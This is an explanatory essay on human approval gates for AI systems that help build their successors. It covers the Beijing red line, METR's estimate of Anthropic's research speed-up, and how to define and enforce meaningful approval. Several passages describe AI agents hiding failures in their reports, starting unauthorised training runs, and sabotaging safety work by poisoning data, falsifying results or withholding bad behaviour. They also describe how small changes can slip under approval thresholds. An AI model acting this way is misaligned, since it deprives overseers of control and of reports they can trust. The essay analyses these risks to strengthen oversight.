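# Human approval of each step in AI self-improvement, and whether it stays binding

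## What an approval gate is and how far AI already does AI research

An approval gate is a rule that a change to an AI system, or its next training run, may not go ahead until a named person or body has approved it. Drug regulators use the same kind of gate when they bar a company from selling a medicine until they have reviewed the trials and agreed. In AI, proposals for approval gates mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work of building the next ones. Proponents would let that process continue only if people review and approve each round, and some would also limit computing power so that reviewers can keep up.

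This kind of gate depends on people who know enough about a change to judge it. For most of the field's history, that could be taken for granted because the people who approved a new model had largely built it themselves, but AI now does a growing part of that work.

### How developers improve a model

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, improve those models in rounds. Researchers have an idea, such as a new way to filter text or score a model's answers, and write the code to try it. They gather data from people and existing models. They choose a training recipe, which specifies the network's design, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many numerical settings. Because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, they usually try the recipe on small models first and extrapolate from the results.

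The next step is the training run, one continuous use of computing power to create or further train a model. The model first learns to predict text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Staff then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour. If they are satisfied, they begin using it inside the company, often well before the public can. Once deployed internally, the model helps develop its successor by writing code, running small experiments, generating training data and grading answers.

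If the new model is better at AI research than the old one, the next round takes less time or yields more, and the round after that starts with a better assistant again. But experiments need chips, which don't get faster just because the researcher does, and easy ideas run out. The loop speeds up only if the gain in research ability from each round outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people do, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

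Good's machine had to surpass people at everything, but a partial self-improvement loop needs much less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, which no developer has shown. Others use the term more widely, for AI doing a rising share of the work, and in that sense the process has begun. The wider sense is the useful one for approval gates, because they need to be in place before people have left the loop.

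### The Beijing statement

The best-known early call for a gate came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, which agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI development. The meeting was part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who received the Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. The participants' page of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, as a signatory. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists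 Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the officials received it with enthusiasm.

The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities". This extension matters because models rarely rewrite themselves while running, and developers instead train successors.

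The clause does not define approval. A manager who clicks "yes" on a summary that the model wrote would satisfy the wording, and so would a panel that spends six months on the evidence. The clause also doesn't specify who must approve a change or how large a change must be to need approval. "Assistance" is arguably more demanding than "approval", because it requires a person to take part in the work as well as permit it, but the signatories set no minimum for assistance either. Under a literal reading, the frontier developers of 2026 comply, because their staff authorise training runs and help to carry them out.

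This is understandable in a short statement. The signatories called their list non-exhaustive and meant to build on it at later meetings, and two groups of scientists from rival countries can agree on a sentence more easily than on a procedure. But the sentence assumed that a human would do a fair amount of the research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily see how much AI research is now done by AI, because most of it happens within a few companies. The fullest outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited METR in. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to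 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the material it saw: test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of training methods, figures for training compute, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

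In the central measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The models improved 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that the public has not seen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the factor of 1.7 Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. An outside body that relied on public models to decide whether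 to approve Anthropic's next step would therefore be using an out-of-date trend.

The headline figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

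Most of METR's staff on the project started out sceptical of this view. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably to compensate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it presents that figure as an informed guess. A simple split of the gain in that proportion would put Anthropic at about twice its old pace with AI and about 1.2 times without it. Other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

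Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports, twice what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had met the same difficulty in a survey it published in May, where participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI raises their productivity.

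METR's findings on autonomy matter at least as much for approval gates as the rate does. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's own assessment is that AI working entirely alone cannot yet produce major advances in the most important parts of training, although some Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life". So in October 2026, each important change still had a person who had worked on it and could presumably say something about it. METR would not promise that this will last. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in its latest view.

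### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that an account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it also means that the more useful the evidence is for judging the acceleration, the stronger the case for keeping it from outsiders.

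METR disclosed limits on its own independence. It takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. These limits give little reason to doubt the main finding. McCandlish largely agrees with it, and Anthropic, which was about to go public, had no obvious motive to invite it.

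The study also allowed a rare comparison between a developer's public and private assessments. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between "just under two" and "about two" is small, but Anthropic had chosen a factor of two as the line to report against.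 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Later that month, METR reported on models that anyone can use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

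### What the developers report about themselves

The most quoted of the companies' self-reported figures is the share of code written by AI. In *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided that the code was worth writing, and a thousand routine lines count for more than the ten that change how a model learns. This may partly explain why a company can have AI write four fifths of its code and speed up by a factor of only about two.

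Anthropic's second measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", is more direct. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude carries the work under human supervision, a category Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate is itself partly AI's work. The figure is compatible with METR's finding on autonomy, since Claude can lead a quarter of all research tasks under supervision without making an important advance alone. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of self-rated data is weak support for that projection, although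 the upward trend is hard to dispute.

In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

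These measures are in different units, and no outsider has verified the two from Anthropic or the one from OpenAI, but they all show the same trend. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed by the company in August 2025 could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones. Some already worried about losing the skill to write and criticise code themselves.

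An engineer who designs an experiment, writes the code and watches the run fail twice learns things that help her judge the result and decide whether to approve the next step. If Claude did that work and she read its summary, she can still approve the step, and the record will show the same signature. It is unclear what human approval adds when the human did little of the work.

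## Which change counts as a step that needs approval

An approval rule needs a definition of a step, the unit of change that must wait for approval. An exact definition has four parts: a kind of event, such as a training run; a measure of its size; a threshold above which it needs approval; and a rule for adding up related events. The scientists in Beijing specified only the kind of event, and only loosely, since "improve" could mean anything from fixing a typo to building a new generation of models.

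### Five candidates

The table compares five events that a rule could count as a step needing approval. The frequencies are rough because frontier developers don't publish them. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (October 2026), found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes into AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

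| Step | How often at a large developer | How visible | How much capability one step can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Many times a day | Full record, but only inside the company | Usually almost none, occasionally a lot |
| Experiment | Many times a day | Computer logs show the run, not always the conclusion | None directly, but it guides later work |
| Change of training recipe | Perhaps weekly | Known to the training team | Small to large, once a training run uses it |
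| Large training run | Every few weeks or months | Hard for insiders to overlook | A whole generation of progress |
| First use of a new model for research | Perhaps monthly | A clear date inside the company, no sign outside | The full gain from training, which then feeds the next round |

At software companies, a second engineer usually already has to approve a code change before it joins the shared codebase. Approving each change separately gives reviewers the finest control. But code changes differ enormously in importance, and changing one number that sets how fast a model learns can matter more than ten thousand lines of interface code. The volume of code is also a problem. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. And someone who reviews one change at a time has no occasion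 to judge the changes' combined effect.

Requiring approval for each experiment would let people stop a line of research before it produced anything, but it is hard to decide where one experiment ends. Business Standard describes a project in which Anthropic gave AI agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in more than 800 hours of combined work. People had set the problem, which amounts to approving the project. Requiring them to approve every trial within it would be a very different rule, and would use up much of the time that the agents saved. OpenAI seems to work in a similar way. In Scribner (2026), *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an OpenAI employee says the training of new experimental models is largely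 automated, with AI systems running experiments as people direct.

Changes to the training recipe are closer to the source of new capability, and a team can list the ones it plans to make. But if only these changes needed approval, a team could still run the old recipe with ten times the compute without approval.

If the step that needs approval is a large training run, reviewers can consider its code, data, recipe and compute together. The rule needs a minimum size, or it would cover every small experimental model. Reviewers have to decide before there is a model to test, so they must rely on small trials and extrapolation. Mistakes at this point are expensive. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a flaw that entered during development, and that some flaws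 may escape detection.

Requiring approval before a model's first use for research gives reviewers a finished model to examine, before it starts helping to build its successors. Judging by the three unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic, this approval might be needed about once a month. Waiting until public release would be too late, because Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. But by first use, the company has already paid for the model and wants to use it, and the review offers no protection against anything that goes wrong during training.

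### One large run or 300 small changes

Suppose a developer doubles the efficiency of its AI research, so that the same compute and staff time yield twice the progress. The rule requires approval for any change that raises efficiency by 1% or more. If a single training run produces the doubling, the gain is 100 times the threshold, so the developer needs approval.

Suppose the doubling comes from 300 equal changes whose effects multiply. Each raises efficiency by a factor of 2^(1/300), or about 1.0023, a gain of 0.23%. That is less than a quarter of the line, so the developer never needs approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers prefer small changes, which are easier to test and undo.

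Lowering the line to 0.2% would in principle cover all 300 changes, but a 1,000-question test can't reliably measure differences that small. If a model answers half the questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Without a far larger test, even a developer acting in good faith couldn't tell which changes were over the line.

Whether a gate catches the 300 changes depends on what kind they are. If they are edits to the code and recipe for the next model, most have little effect until a training run combines them, so a gate on large runs covers their combined effect. The reviewers would then face 300 changes at once, most of which nobody outside the team had looked at. If the changes are small training runs that each develop the same model a little further, a gate with a minimum run size misses all of them. If they are changes to prompts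 and tools, a gate on training runs never applies because no training takes place. A gate on first research use covers the combined effect if the changes end in a new model. Otherwise, it does so only if the rule treats the altered system as a new one.

One remedy is to require approval whenever the total gain since the last approval passes a limit. With a limit of 10%, the 42nd change would trigger a review, and the whole doubling would take seven reviews instead of one or none. A gain of 10% is also much easier to measure than one of 0.23%. US banking law has a comparable rule that makes it an offence in itself to split a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit.

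Bodkin and colleagues group changes by purpose instead. They propose comprehension audits, in which researchers must explain their work to independent auditors without help from AI. The unit of audit is a "contribution", defined as a meaningful unit of research work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. A contribution can contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and whoever directed the work answers for all of it.

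Grouping changes by purpose gives reviewers something coherent to understand, but it also needs a cumulative limit. The 300 changes would form a single contribution if one team made them all to speed up training. If thirty teams made ten each for different reasons, they would form thirty contributions, and no reviewer would be responsible for judging the doubling.

### Hard cases

If a model keeps learning while people use it, which is called continual learning, its training is arguably a single run that never ends. A rule requiring approval for each training run, read literally, would then let one approval at the start cover everything the model ever learns. Reviewers could instead examine a saved copy every month, but a model may learn very little in one month and a great deal in the next. A cumulative limit, which requires new approval once the model has changed by a set amount since the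 last one, would work better.

Developers can also get more out of an unchanged model by giving it better instructions, better tools, or a program that runs many copies on parts of a problem. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, the Gemini model proposes algorithms, an automatic test scores them, and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) reports that Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve data-centre scheduling, chip design and the process of training AI. A rule that covered only changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would not have applied when Google assembled AlphaEvolve.

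The word "self" is also unclear, and Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training tested training techniques on a separate language model with 30 billion parameters, then used the results to change how it approached its next experiments. The language model's benchmark scores rose modestly over four rounds.

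Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that he doubts such experiments lead to recursive self-improvement, because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. An approval rule has to deal with these experiments either way. A rule that covered only systems that improve themselves would not require approval for A-Evolve-Training, or for two models that took turns improving each other. The Beijing statement partly closes this gap by also covering the creation of new systems, but only those at least about as capable as their creator.

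Training data creates a similar link between models. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that large companies routinely use output from their biggest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. AI can also write large numbers of maths problems, and developers can use those that pass checks to train future models. Counting every such use as self-improvement would make many ordinary models need approval on that ground alone, while counting none could let an unapproved model pass much of its ability to a successor. Transformer adds that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on AI outputs. An approval threshold based on the compute in a training run would therefore understate what the new model gained.

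These cases become easier if the rule applies to a whole research system, meaning a model together with the prompts, tools and programs around it. The developer would need approval before using a system for AI research if its ability at that work had risen by more than a set amount since the last approval. The rule would apply whether the gain came from a training run, continual learning, better tools or another model's output. But it depends on tests of research ability, and METR's staff have found that ability increasingly hard to measure. Developers would still need approval for large training runs, because a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it.

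### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Each of these repairs makes the rule more precise but adds something else to measure. Some AI researchers doubt that this can work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Where relevant, they also asked about the Beijing clause.

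Field and colleagues state in their abstract that 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues instead cite 14 of 25, from the same paper's chart of how seriously each participant rated the risk. Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts. The difference may come from the method, since they used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories for the charts, while the first author alone identified the themes in the text. By either count, a majority considered the risk serious.

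The participants were split on red lines. Field and colleagues chart the positions by type of employer but give no totals in the text, and they left out transcripts in which the participant expressed no clear view. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

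A forecasting researcher raised the objection most relevant to approval gates, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. "No autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody can measure it. A score on a particular benchmark is easy to measure, but using it as the red line could flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Another participant gave the example of compiler optimisation. A compiler turns code into instructions that a chip can carry out, so an AI system that improves one may make every later training run slightly cheaper. It is unclear whether that should count as self-improvement.

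The objection is right about any single measure, as the hard cases above show, but it has less force against a gate than against a red line. When a red line triggers a halt, the threshold has to match the danger closely because a false alarm is very disruptive. A gate only triggers a review, so a crude threshold is tolerable because a false alarm just takes up some of the reviewers' time. That advantage shrinks if each review takes months.

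Participants also worried about timing. One expected a threshold fixed today to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. Another pointed out that a line drawn too late is useless when people need it. A former employee of a frontier developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair defence of simple rules, because everyone can see whether a developer has kept to them.

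The sample of 25 was small and not random. About one in seven of those invited took part, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also ended just before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so some participants who thought the problem was distant may have changed their minds since.

### Routine development or recursion

Another way to limit the number of approvals is to exempt routine development. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, began a project with the Future of Life Institute on governing self-improving AI (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call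 for stronger safeguards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by two conditions. An AI system must improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. A model that writes a faster data filter for engineers is doing routine work. If the filter makes the next model a better researcher, and that model improves the filter again, the process has become recursive.

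The second condition is a good reason to require approval before a new version is first used for research, because it can't make further improvements until then. But the Institute for Security and Technology expects recursion to build up through many improvements in models, tools and the ways of connecting them. Any single change may therefore look routine, and exempting routine changes one by one would bring back the problem of the 300. The institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

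The Chinese commentary in Huxiu sorts AI research into five levels by how much of it the AI controls. Ordinary assistance, the lowest level, would need no extra limits. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure would face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. A system that carried out most of the research process would need a special licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement would be prohibited in principle. People would also have to approve all major changes before deployment. As with any threshold, small changes could fall below "major" and escape approval, but a licence for the whole arrangement would cover 300 small changes as well as one large one.

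This approach also partly answers an objection in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. He supports laws to keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop successors, but he fears that policymakers will end up treating any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although it is a longstanding practice in the field. A rule based on who directs the research would not cover most of that practice. Sarma and colleagues found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

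Even so, it may be hard to pinpoint when a developer moves up a level. The steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads presumably came from many separate decisions to delegate a little more. A scheme of levels would need its own cumulative limit, perhaps a maximum share of research that AI can lead before the developer must apply for the next licence.

### Steps that never reach the gate

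All these rules assume that someone submits the change. A training run used to require a team of people who knew about it. AI agents can now do much of the work of setting one up, and Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. A run could therefore start without any person deciding to start it.

For this reason, a short 2025 paper that builds on the Beijing clause includes detection among its four minimum safeguards for automated AI research. It calls for frontier developers to have robust tools to detect when AI agents inside the company misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. An agent might start such a run without being hostile, because its task seemed to call for one. An outsider who had taken control of an agent could also use it to influence future models, a danger that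 Sarma and colleagues raise. Human staff can also bypass an approval gate in good faith, if they regard a run as only an experiment.

To detect unauthorised training runs, the developer first needs to know which job each chip is working on, who or what started it, and which approval covers it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 99% of their time. The remaining 1% comes to 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for a good deal of further training on an existing model. The company therefore can't reliably enforce an approval threshold below that amount, even if its policy sets one. It also needs to find an unauthorised run before it finishes, because a finished run leaves a new model that no one approved.

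Outsiders are in a weaker position because they depend on the developer for the records. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following such rules.

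## What makes an approval meaningful, and what makes a gate binding

When a change reaches the gate and a manager signs for it, her signature shows that she permitted the change, but not that she looked at it or was able to judge it. The Beijing scientists did not settle what a meaningful approval requires, and a year later Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for one "remain unclear".

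### Four things people call approval

Authorising a step means giving permission without which it could not go ahead. Being told of a step means learning that it will happen or has happened, without deciding anything. Reviewing a step means examining evidence about it against some standard. Understanding a step means knowing what the change does and why, well enough to answer questions without prepared answers.

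A person can easily do one of these without the others. A government that only receives notice of a training run has no say in it. An engineer may understand a change thoroughly but have no power over it. A board can authorise a run in five minutes without reviewing anything. A reviewer can spend a week on the evidence and still misunderstand it. The Beijing statement's "explicit human approval", read literally, requires only authorisation.

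Understanding is the hardest of these to define. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, in which understanding a subject means, roughly, being committed to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports inferences beyond the obvious. The paper lists five abilities that a decision-maker should be able to demonstrate: explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising. For example, someone who understands a new data filter, rather than having only memorised a description of it, can predict what would happen to the model if the filter were twice as strict.

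*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what it is about and what it is for. The paper also separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gives the answers it gives, so requiring such an explanation would block every training run, including those designed entirely by people. A rule can reasonably require the approver to know what the researchers changed, why they expected the change to help, how they tested it and what they left untested.

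### Three managers

A manager who approves a new training recipe after reading a two-page summary by the AI system that devised it has authorised the recipe but reviewed only the summary. If the AI left out a failed experiment, nothing in the summary would alert her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that agents' reports can conceal failures, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A clear summary may lead the manager to believe that she understands the recipe, but her belief is poor evidence that she does. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites studies that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding.

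A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Barrett and colleagues observe that a good safety case used to show that its creators understood the system. AI can now produce a coherent one that no person has thought through, so these documents are weaker evidence of understanding than they once were.

Some of Anthropic's research may already be approved this way. In the 26% of its work that Claude "leads", a person approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's definition doesn't require that person to understand the work. Many of these people doubtless do, but the figure doesn't show how many.

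Another manager approves changes whenever the test scores rise. He at least looks at evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's own account, but a score can rise for different reasons. If a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 60% to 66%, the model may have become better at mathematics, copies of the test questions may have got into its training data, or it may have found a weakness in the scoring program. Someone has to investigate to find out which. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar shortcut among developers who oversee coding agents and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts.

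The manager's habit of relying on a test is sensible when the test covers everything that matters. *Ascertaining Learning* distinguishes bounded checks, which take less effort than doing the work, from unbounded ones, which require a high level of competence. If a program accepts only a thousand different inputs, a bounded check can confirm that a faster version gives the same output for all of them. No bounded check can confirm that a new training recipe hasn't made a model more willing to deceive people.

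A manager who steps in only when an alarm sounds has authorised the whole process in advance. She doesn't hear about the steps that don't set off the alarm, so whoever chose its settings has in effect decided on them. Some AI development now works in close to this way. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on its third step. Bodkin and colleagues explain that at this step development is automated and people manage by exception.

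When the alarm does sound, the manager has to work out quickly what the process was doing, even though she hasn't been following it. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who go from taking part in the work to watching it lose track of the situation, yet they have to step in when they most need to understand it.

Alarms can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people needn't review every action by hand, because automated checks and restricted permissions can keep an AI system's consequential activity within limits that people can assess. On this view, managing by exception could be acceptable for a thousand small experiments but reckless for a large training run. When a person does have to review a step, the paper calls her approval "largely formal" unless she has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene,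 and some way to change the result.

### The "bare minimum" proposal

The paper by Clymer and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop organised by the Safe AI Forum, with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries. The participants generally agreed on two thresholds in the automation of AI research, and on four recommendations that developers should have implemented by the time they reach those thresholds.

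At Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A developer has crossed this threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. This is a better measure than the share of code written by AI, because it reflects whether the code was worth having.

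METR's figures allow a rough guess at where Anthropic stood in October 2026, if its pace of improvement can stand in for productivity. Anthropic was improving at about twice its old pace with AI and would have improved at about 1.2 times the old pace without it, so giving up AI would slow it by 40%. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, laying off half of them would slow it by 50%, and Anthropic would be short of the threshold. But progress probably depends less strongly on staff than that, because experiments also need chips. If progress rose with the square root of staff numbers, the layoffs would slow it by about 29%, and Anthropic would be past the threshold. The 40% is also probably too low, since Anthropic was already using some AI in the period that METR took as its baseline. Anthropic is plausibly near Threshold One, though no developer is likely to test this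 directly.

In their first recommendation, Clymer and colleagues say that by that point developers should know and "fully understand" the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe. These details include the training process, the design of safety measures and the experiments used to evaluate risks. Developers should also not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

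Their concern is sabotage by an AI agent with goals that its developer didn't intend. Such an agent might plant harmful material in training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when evaluating other models. A manager who relied on the agent's summary would be depending on it to report its own sabotage.

The recommendation goes well beyond the Beijing clause because it calls for understanding of safety-critical details and restricts AI's part in the review. It is also manageable, since nobody has to understand every change that only makes training cheaper. But someone has to decide which details are safety-critical, and a filter that engineers wrote to save money may turn out to be safety-critical. The recommendation addresses developers as organisations, and a company with thousands of staff may collectively understand a training run that the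 person approving it does not. The paper gives no test of whether the company or the approver understands it.

At Threshold Two, AI agents could improve rapidly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. They would need less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should be ready to inform their home governments rapidly of potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and to protect their critical software from theft by people or AI systems. Governments would be informed, but they might need new legal powers to authorise or refuse anything, as the paper acknowledges.

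Crossing either threshold would not stop any work. Clymer and colleagues describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action" that bind no individual or company. The thresholds were meant to give researchers and policymakers a shared deadline, because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Even a developer that began when the paper appeared in April 2025 would have needed until after April 2027, which is too late if Anthropic is already near Threshold One.

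### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that an individual approver could fail, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep to oversee it meaningfully while AI does much of the work. A person below the threshold can still approve things but could not take charge if something went wrong, so their approval is not meaningful oversight.

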